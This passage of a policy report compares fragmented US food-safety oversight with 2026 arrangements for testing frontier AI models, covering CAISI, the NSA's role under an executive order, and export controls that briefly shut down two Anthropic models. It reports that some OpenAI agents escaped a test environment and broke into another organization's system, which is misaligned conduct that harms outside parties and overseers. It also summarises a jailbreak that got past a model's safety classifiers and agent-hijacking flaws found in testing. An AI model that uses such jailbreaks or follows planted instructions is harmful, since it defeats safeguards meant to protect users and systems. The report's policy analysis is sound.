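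Under a 1999 plan, the FDA was responsible for the barns where hens lay eggs, and FSIS for the plants that pack them. The FDA had never visited the barns of the company that recalled its eggs. Its first detailed salmonella rule for egg farms took effect for large producers in July 2010, when the outbreak was at its peak.

But USDA employees were there regularly. Graders from the department's marketing service worked in the packing plant, where companies paid them to check egg quality. Two weeks before the recall, another employee of that service inspected the barns to see whether the hens had enough space. He noticed rodents and piles of manure, which the FDA later identified as probable causes of the contamination, but he didn't report them and wasn't required to. A USDA laboratory had known for more than four months that samples from the barns had tested positive, according to the USDA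 Office of Inspector General's *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012).

USDA's laboratory had promised its customers confidentiality. Its officials also worried that if they alone had to report positive tests, egg companies would use other laboratories. They said they would share their results if every laboratory had to do the same. CAISI has a similar problem with AI companies, which can stop submitting models if they dislike what it does with the results.

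The inspector general concluded that better communication might have limited the recall and the illnesses. This is plausible, although the audit covered only USDA, and the FDA might not have acted quickly on a warning. USDA's lawyers decided in 2011 that FSIS did have authority to inspect laying barns, in coordination with the FDA. FSIS replied that it could choose not to use it. This behavior fits James Q. Wilson's account of agencies, because eggs were a distraction from FSIS's main work on meat and another agency could take the blame.

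Enforcement was also a problem. FSIS clearly had authority over egg storage temperatures, but almost 35 percent of companies repeatedly kept eggs too warm without facing serious penalties, including the company later blamed for the August recall. Having officials on site didn't guarantee compliance either. In 2014 the company behind Wright County Egg pleaded guilty to bribing a USDA inspector to release eggs that had failed quality standards.

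USDA's marketing service and the FDA signed a new agreement in March 2011. The service's employees now report serious sanitation problems to the FDA, and companies that use its graders must tell them immediately about a positive salmonella test, all without a merger or a new law.

### How catfish became USDA's responsibility

The egg case involved an agency avoiding a job. With catfish, an industry asked Congress to give it a different regulator.

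American catfish farmers, mostly in the South, were losing customers to cheaper fish from Vietnam. Imports grew from an estimated 2 percent of the American market in 2002 to 23 percent in 2010. In 2002 Congress stopped importers from using the name "catfish" for the main Vietnamese species. In the 2008 farm bill it moved catfish inspection from the FDA to FSIS, with the support of Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi, the leading catfish state. Countries exporting catfish to the United States, like those exporting meat, would now first have to show that their inspection systems were equivalent to the American one.

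GAO's *Seafood Safety* (2012) found little evidence that assigning catfish inspection to FSIS would make catfish safer. FSIS had based its case on salmonella, but it could point to only one outbreak, in 1991, and coleslaw rather than catfish might have caused it. A 1998 study that FSIS cited had concluded that the risk from bacteria in catfish was practically zero. FSIS expected the program to cost the government and industry about $14 million a year. A plant that handled catfish and other seafood might have to deal with FSIS, the FDA, and the fisheries service, which many companies paid for voluntary inspections.

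GAO had already questioned the move in a March 2011 report. The Catfish Farmers of America replied that reversing it would "put consumers at greater risk", according to Food Safety News' *GAO Report Backpedals, Catfish Farmers Say* (2011). Drug residues gave them a better argument than salmonella did. Fish farmers sometimes use drugs that are illegal in the United States, and residues of some of them can cause cancer. In fiscal year 2011, the FDA examined only about 3.4 percent of seafood shipments and tested 0.7 percent in a laboratory. Officials at the fisheries service told GAO that drugs and chemicals were more likely hazards in catfish than salmonella was. FSIS had started by looking mainly at chemicals, but the White House budget office told it to focus on salmonella because that was more practical to evaluate.

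The FDA's oversight of imports had a real weakness, but that doesn't explain why Congress moved catfish to the Department of Agriculture and left shrimp, which is also farmed abroad, with the FDA. GAO preferred to strengthen the FDA's checks on all imported seafood.

FSIS began inspecting catfish in 2016 and still does. That May the Senate voted 55 to 43 to cancel the program, but the House didn't. At a hearing that December in the U.S. House of Representatives (2016), an opening statement called the move to FSIS an apparent attempt to hinder foreign firms and cited nine GAO reports against it. Supporters pointed to imported shipments that FSIS had already rejected because of banned drugs. Consumers may therefore have benefited from a policy that Congress adopted mainly to protect farmers.

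### Genetically engineered food under the 1986 framework

When companies began developing genetically engineered crops, the Reagan administration decided that it needed neither a new agency nor a new law. The Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which the White House science office published in June 1986, divided the work among existing agencies. They would generally judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, and not by the fact that someone had engineered it. (Some people now propose dividing AI by type of risk in much the same way.)

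For example, three agencies regulate corn that produces its own insecticide, each under a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. USDA considers whether the plant could become a pest. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates the insecticide, and the FDA covers the safety of the rest of the food, usually through a voluntary consultation with the company.

Dividing oversight by product sometimes worked badly. In 1998 the EPA approved an insect-resistant corn called StarLink for animal feed but not for people, because the insecticide it produced might cause allergies. The approval depended on farmers and grain dealers keeping StarLink out of human food, but nobody enforced this well, and in 2000 it turned up in taco shells. The CDC later tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them, but the recalls were expensive.

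The old laws could also leave a gap. For years USDA's authority over an engineered plant usually depended on whether the developer had used genetic material from a plant pest, such as a bacterium that scientists use to carry new genes into plant cells. Developers could avoid review by using another method. In 2016 USDA said it had no authority over a mushroom that a scientist had edited with CRISPR to stop it from turning brown. The mushroom was probably harmless, but the method used to make it was a poor guide to its risk.

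The law that applied to genetically engineered animals was demanding and poorly suited to them. The FDA treated the added DNA in a fast-growing salmon as a "new animal drug". The salmon's developer waited about 20 years for approval, which came in 2015.

The framework's defenders can point out that engineered crops spread quickly across American farms, and that in 2016 a committee of the National Academies found no substantiated evidence that eating them was riskier than eating conventional crops. A new agency might have taken years to get started and would have needed many of the same scientists. But crops change fairly slowly, and a company must usually grow seed for several seasons before it has much to sell, so the agencies had time to correct mistakes.

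### Cultured meat and the hand-over at harvest

Cell-cultured meat fell under both agencies' authority. To make it, a company takes cells from a living animal or an egg, grows them in a steel tank, and forms them into something like a chicken cutlet. The FDA had experience with cell cultures, while the USDA regulated meat.

Many cattle producers wanted USDA in charge, partly because it approves meat labels in advance and might stop cell-cultured meat companies from using words such as "beef". In August 2018 the North American Meat Institute and Memphis Meats, a startup now called Upside Foods, asked the White House to have the FDA and USDA share oversight. The agencies reached a formal agreement on March 7, 2019.

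The agreement divides the work by stage of production. The FDA oversees the collection of cells, the banks where companies store them, and their growth in the tank. At harvest, when the cells leave the tank for processing into food, FSIS takes over responsibility for livestock and poultry, inspecting the processing and approving the label. The FDA oversees cultured seafood throughout, except for catfish.

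Upside's chicken was the first product to go through the process. In November 2022 the FDA said it had no further questions about the chicken's safety, and on June 21, 2023, USDA allowed Upside and a competitor, Good Meat, to start selling. In 2025 the FDA completed its review of Wildtype's cultured salmon, which did not also need approval from FSIS.

The division for cultured meat was more careful than the one for eggs, because the agencies chose a specific hand-over point before anyone in the country was selling the product. Sales have been tiny, so the agreement hasn't been tested much. Several states, starting with Florida and Alabama in 2024, have banned cultured meat regardless of what federal regulators decide.

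### Why there is still no single food agency

GAO (2004) found that separate laws and agreements determined who inspected which food, "without strategic design" for protecting public health. In 2007, GAO put federal food safety oversight on its list of high-risk government programs, mainly because of this fragmentation. That oversight now involves at least 30 laws and 15 agencies.

Many people have proposed a single food safety agency. For years, Senator Dick Durbin and Representative Rosa DeLauro introduced bills to create one. In 2015 President Obama asked Congress for authority to combine the two inspection systems inside the health department. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed combining them inside USDA.

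The two presidents agreed on the merger but disagreed about which department should run the combined agency, which helps explain why it never happened. Consumer groups tend to distrust USDA because it promotes farm products, while farm-state members of Congress don't want to lose meat inspection to a health agency. Congressional committees also have the same reason to resist this merger that kept the SEC and the CFTC apart. The Institute of Medicine counted 28 House and Senate committees with some oversight of food safety laws in 1998.

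There are also reasonable arguments for leaving the system alone. GAO itself warned in 2011 that a reorganization would be complicated and could cause short-term disruption and raise costs, according to Corporations and Health Watch's *GAO Finds US Regulation of Food Safety Inconsistent, Ineffective and Inefficient* (2011). Canada combined its federal food inspectors in 1997, but a listeria outbreak from deli meat still killed more than 20 people in 2008. GAO has good evidence that the American system wastes money and inspects similar foods very differently, but much less evidence on how many illnesses a merger would prevent.

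By 2017 GAO was making the more modest request that the White House write a national food safety strategy, which would not require moving any agency (GAO's *Food Safety* (2017)). In January 2025 the White House budget office said there were no plans for one. The FDA and FSIS had also missed their latest goals for reducing foodborne illness.

The two agencies were still separate in 2026. Some responsibilities within USDA were also unclear. GAO reported in 2025 that FSIS and the department's animal health service, which runs the laboratory that had tested the Iowa samples, still had no clear agreement about who should deal with bacteria that start on a farm and end up in a meat plant.

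## Testing frontier models: the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House

Federal law divides food inspection, however strangely, between the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, but it doesn't specify who should test frontier models. The White House has therefore been able to reassign that job through an executive order and some informal requests, and it did so several times in 2026.

### A testing center with no legal powers

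The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in November 2023, two days after the president signed his order on AI safety. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on measurement standards for industry since 1901 and had just published a guide to managing AI risks. NIST already employed some of the scientists the institute needed, and because it was not a regulator, companies had little to fear from showing it unreleased models.

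In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Its testers mostly look for capabilities that matter to national security, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and for ways around a model's safeguards. In 2025, for example, they found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and use a computer for a customer. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken over the computer it was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

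OpenAI had its own reasons to fix that flaw quickly. A finding that would delay a major release would test the voluntary arrangement more, because nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the government has to act on CAISI's findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents for their mid-2026 models, credited Britain's testing institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with finding none. This is only weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because it may have found weaknesses that the companies could not mention.

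CAISI is small. Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that it had roughly 30 employees. A two-year government loan brought its funding for 2026 to about $15 million, 50% more than its regular budget.

### Testing inside a department that promotes business

The Commerce Department exists largely to help American companies grow. Some members of the House science committee have discussed moving CAISI to another department because they worry that this mission could conflict with safety, according to Transformer.

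CAISI also has a promotional role. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he told it to defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Lutnick announced that American AI dominates. The measurements may well be right, but a center that is supposed to help American models win has less reason to publish equally blunt findings about them. It came closer to doing so in late 2024, when it and its British counterpart published their tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

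There is little public evidence that the department has softened a test to help a company. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, which suggests it is willing to act against companies in an industry it promotes. According to Gold, much of the industry wants CAISI to be the government's main contact for testing. Companies probably want this partly because they respect its expertise and partly because they expect it to be lenient.

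### April to June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. The same month, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, but the White House removed him after four days.

Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Letting a developer's former employee judge its models also raised an ordinary conflict-of-interest concern, but barring such people would exclude many of those who know how to test them. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been CAISI's acting director since then, according to ABC News.

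On May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's AI plans, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. For the first time, it had agreements with all the best-known American developers.

A few days later CAISI deleted the announcement. People familiar with the decision told Gold that the White House had requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. CAISI kept testing models, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

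CAISI could have published its reports without the details that could help criminals, such as exactly how a model breaks into computers. Without any reports, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI found a serious problem that the company ignored. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigns to whom

Trump signed the planned order on June 2. Section 3, which covers frontier model testing, gives CAISI's parent a much smaller role than CAISI's existing work would suggest.

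Three officials had 60 days to set up the new system: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks. NIST was only one of the bodies they had to consult.

| Task in section 3 | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
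| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Make the "covered frontier model" determination | The NSA director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials |
| Choose the partners that get early access | Developers and the federal government together | Nobody named |

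Clause (a) covers the benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's ability in cyberattack and cyberdefense. The agencies must also choose a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The text in the Federal Register then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Grammatically, the phrase could mean setting the threshold or applying it to each model, but most accounts assume that it includes designating each model. The director must first consult several officials, none of them from the Treasury or Commerce. Developers learn the results only "as appropriate".

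Clause (b) describes the voluntary part. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The early release is meant to let partners such as banks or power companies use the model to find flaws in their own software before attackers get the same tool. The 30 days are counted back from the release to these partners, so the public release could come later.

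Clause (c) is the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. In May Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March, reportedly led the opposition to the draft. He argued that companies could comply with the shorter period without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

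But testers may need longer than 30 days, especially if the company disputes what they find. The order has no procedure for settling such a dispute. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, points out that a developer could apparently release the model anyway but would have to worry about retaliation.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that companies cannot see or contest the test behind the designation. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote. The order attaches no legal duties to the label, but the rest of the government can see from it that the NSA considers a model dangerous. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed how the government could use export controls against such a model.

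The Congressional Research Service identified weaknesses in the arrangement. Developers can decline to take part, and agencies can define covered models too narrowly. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models are also an attractive target for foreign spies.

### The case for the NSA as tester

The NSA employs people who break into foreign networks, and they can judge whether a model's hacking skills are new and dangerous or only seem impressive to non-experts. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government, describes the NSA's technical cyber staff as among the strongest in the government.

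The agency also has the facilities and security clearances to compare a model's abilities with secret information about what foreign intelligence services can already do. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that it is hard for anyone outside government to check whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Adler was arguing for a stronger CAISI, which also does classified work, but his point supports the NSA's case at least as much. Keeping the benchmark classified also prevents developers from training a model on its questions.

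The NSA already has an AI Security Center, which works with CAISI on evaluations. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the center the added job of helping willing companies protect their models from theft. This includes running mock attacks with them, helping to vet employees and making data centers more secure. The NSA will learn a lot about how the companies work by doing this, which should make it a better tester.

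### The case for a civilian tester

Outside researchers can't check a classified benchmark. If the NSA sets the threshold badly, a company may not learn enough to explain the mistake, and nobody else will be able to explain it either. Some administration officials also told Gold that the NSA's rules for sensitive information would complicate testing and that only CAISI had the right staff for it.

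The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another organization's system. A benchmark for hacking skill can show that a model is able to do this, but not necessarily whether it will do it without being asked. Testing for biological weapons risks would need different experts, many of whom work at the Energy Department's national laboratories. CAISI's mandate includes both biological and cyber risks, but with 30 people it can't cover either very thoroughly.

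Horizon argues that these agencies are in charge because frontier models first caused alarm over cyberattacks. This seems right. If a model had first alarmed the government by designing a biological virus, the order would probably have put health officials or the Energy Department's laboratories in the lead, and the NSA might have had no role.

OpenAI and others in the industry have asked for a civilian evaluator. They may believe it would do better work, but they also sell to foreign customers, who may not like an American spy agency examining a product before they can buy it.

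### An agency that both attacks and defends

The most serious objection to the NSA is that it also spies on foreign governments by exploiting weaknesses in their computers and phones. The agency protects the military's and intelligence agencies' classified systems, and its director commands the military's offensive and defensive cyber operations.

Both of the NSA's goals concern national security, so this is not a dual mandate in the usual sense, but the goals can require opposite decisions. When the NSA finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who installs the fix, including the people the NSA wants to spy on. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, and hope that nobody else finds it.

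For years the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret. Someone obtained EternalBlue, the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The NSA had warned Microsoft by then, and Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

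A White House-led process now decides whether to disclose such flaws. The NSA provides its secretariat, and Commerce and the Treasury also take part. The process was designed for people who occasionally discover flaws, and it may not work well when a model can find thousands. The June order mentions limits on how the government may use a developer's model but doesn't say what they are. It also has no rule for flaws that the NSA discovers while testing a model.

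Combining attack and defense in one agency can also improve defense. In the 1970s the NSA advised NIST's predecessor on a new public encryption standard. It helped strengthen part of the design against a form of attack that academics did not publish until 1990. But it also pushed for a shorter key, and by 1998 a private group could build a machine for under $250,000 that found the key in less than three days. Outsiders had no way to know at the time that the NSA had both strengthened and weakened the standard.

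NIST had a worse experience with an NSA-backed method for generating random numbers, which it included in a 2006 standard. Cryptographers soon noticed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had planted this weakness, and NIST withdrew the method. The episode hurt NIST's reputation even though the NSA was probably responsible, so CAISI has reason to be careful about working too closely with the NSA.

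In December 2013 a group of experts appointed by President Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency within the Pentagon. The group reasoned that a body meant to secure computers should not belong to one that exploits them. It also wanted different people to run the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Obama rejected the proposal for separate leaders and did not carry out the one to split off the defensive arm. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its spying and defensive directorates, reasoning that each side learns from the other. In 2019 it again created a separate cybersecurity directorate, which still reported to the NSA's director.

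The same conflict could arise over AI companies' own research. Suppose a company's model found a weakness in a widely used encryption method, the company told the government, and the NSA asked it to keep the finding quiet and pause further work.

A purely defensive agency might also ask for silence about a weakness, because publishing it before anyone can fix it helps attackers. An agency that wanted to exploit the weakness would make the same request. The NSA's motive might be entirely protective, but neither the public nor the company deciding whether to cooperate could tell. A separate defensive agency would have less of this problem.

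### How the Treasury got involved

The Treasury had almost no role in AI policy before Mythos, but it has long been responsible for protecting banks from cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. That month, he and Vice President JD Vance questioned the chief executives of AI and technology companies about security. Under the June order, the Treasury leads the new clearinghouse for software flaws and shares responsibility for the benchmark.

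CISA would have been a more obvious place for the clearinghouse, since it coordinates security advice for all 16 sectors the government counts as critical infrastructure, from banks to water systems. But the administration had cut CISA's staff by about a third and wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. CISA had also had several acting directors but no Senate-confirmed leader. The Brennan Center concluded that the order relies on the Treasury to fill the resulting gap, and that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks.

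In June it wasn't publicly clear which Treasury offices would do the work, according to Horizon. The department also hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. This suggests the secretary wanted the role more than the department did. Agencies may avoid unfamiliar tasks, as James Q. Wilson argued, but a cabinet secretary who has the president's trust can still volunteer his agency for one.

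Bessent's access to Trump also affected the decisions about Anthropic. He and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access to its models. CAISI seems to have tested the blocked model days before Anthropic took it offline. But Transformer found that this evaluation had little influence on what happened, while a group of presidential advisers and business leaders had more.

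### CAISI's staff move toward the White House

If the White House is going to make the important decisions anyway, there is an argument for having the testers nearby. On October 12, The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized the report, a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The White House had caused some of these problems by keeping CAISI out of meetings with other agencies.

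A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Commerce had been sharing control since about April and did not simply lose it in a dispute in the autumn.

By November the people who knew about the arrangement described it as informal, which makes it hard to say who would be responsible if someone changed or suppressed a test result. Congress can question Kratsios and Cairncross, whose positions require Senate confirmation, but it has much less access to Wiles and other presidential aides. CAISI has no statute like the one that protects the National Transportation Safety Board, and its staff would report to people who also help decide whether companies may release the models.

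CAISI also changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after the September order on terminology, which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate federal work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, whom the Senate confirmed as director of national intelligence in July. As director he oversees the intelligence agencies as a group, including the NSA, although the NSA is also part of the Pentagon.

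The task force reports to Trump and Wiles. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and Sacks advises from outside. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) does not list Lutnick as a member, although his department contains both the main civilian tester and the office that blocked Anthropic's models.

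Trump wrote that the force would make sure America continued to lead the world in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Under its charter, the force must plan for AI-enabled threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". The worry about capture is reasonable, because large AI companies could persuade the government to write rules that only they can afford to follow. But the force essentially has two goals, to protect the public and to keep America in the lead, and Clayton has been fairly open that he is worried about falling behind. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and rejected the AI companies' own calls for a coordinated slowdown.

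The force's first big task is a report on the technology's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, or by about February 2027. It will also examine how the government handles reports of security breaches. Trump has asked his council of science and technology advisers for another report on risks. Sacks co-chairs the council, whose members include Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. They know the industry well but also have a lot of money invested in it.

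By October 16 the force had begun work and was telling AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). No statute lets the force punish a company for not reporting incidents, so it would have to rely on another agency's powers or on companies' fear of the president. Its recommendations are supposed to show how agencies can respond better with the powers they already have, but better coordination alone would not give CAISI access to a model that a company did not want to share.

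## Stopping a release: export controls and the 2026 review framework

In June 2026, before the Super Intelligence Force existed, the White House used the Commerce Department's export controls to stop two of Anthropic's models.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

The administration already distrusted Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic tried to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government and Anthropic also disagreed over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing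 for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released a public version of the model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports that fear of China was one motive for the controls.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work, while the public got Fable 5, which had extra safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

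Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable that week, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards), and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models.

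On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and Commerce gave it 90 minutes. At Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to say that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei called back that night after realizing he would have to take the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. Willison (2026), a software developer who was querying Fable about once a minute, got his last answer at 9:57 p.m.

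The letter required a license for access by foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the only quick way to comply was to cut off everyone. Lutnick's reported answer is awkward for his department because the export rules cover foreigners' access and give the department no general power over what Americans use in the United States.

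### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the president, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate, and that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

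Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. Amazon's report also included one case in which Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its smaller Haiku 4.5 and models from two competitors, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could do it.

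Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside security experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. The government said it had run its own tests, but it did not publish them. On the public evidence, this jailbreak gave attackers very little.

The government still had a reason to worry. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills, and Amazon had shown that they could fail. Anthropic answered that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also thought that no developer could currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, hardly any new model could stay on the market.

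### How access returned

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, June 16. The next day Trump and Amodei attended the same G7 meeting in France, where allied governments called for cooperation on safety standards. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the evidence behind his order, the criteria for lifting it, and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

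The last question was hard to answer from outside. Lutnick had signed the order. Axios puts him at the center of the dispute, while Transformer thinks he had less influence than some of the others. Bessent helped start the crackdown by taking up Amazon's warning, but later pushed to restore access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for demands friendlier to the industry. Sacks defended the order in public but also said the problem should be easy to resolve. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon was right to drop Anthropic.

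Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refused harmless requests from programmers more often.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not yet release Fable, although it had the stronger safeguards. This makes sense under export law, which is largely about who receives a product. The government knew who would use Mythos, but anyone could sign up for Fable.

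Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable was available worldwide again on July 1. According to DW, Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

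### What the export law was for

According to Just Security, Commerce's earlier "is informed" letters to chip companies concerned particular buyers in China whose work might involve weapons of mass destruction. In its letter to Anthropic, Commerce named two products and treated every foreigner as a risky customer.

It relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process the section requires. The second was a regulation against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce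 a factual basis for worrying about those services, but found no precedent for a worldwide ban on that ground.

The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over the underlying technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June.

Commerce's best reply is that foreign rivals could copy a model through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. A skilled person can sometimes do this, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States explicitly exclude object code. If the risk of reverse engineering doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should.

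Commerce would have had a stronger case for controlling the model's weights. A Biden-era rule would have put some weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. Even that rule would not have justified the shutdown, because a control on weights would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed to fix the jailbreak, as Rozenshtein points out.

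The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's policy on chip exports. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the order "baffling" because the administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies from Anthropic's models (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch decides something of great economic or political importance. That doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down Trump's emergency tariffs, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Legion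 dropped its case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Commerce could therefore send another such letter, and another company might also regain access before a judge could decide whether the letter was legal.

### GPT-5.6: a delay without an order

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it began with a small group of customers. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the request followed concerns from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, and the administration would approve customers case by case. Neither office has a general legal power to block a product.

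Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the delay "bad news" when he announced it. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders of computer systems. But the company thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. By July 8 the administration had given it a "green light".

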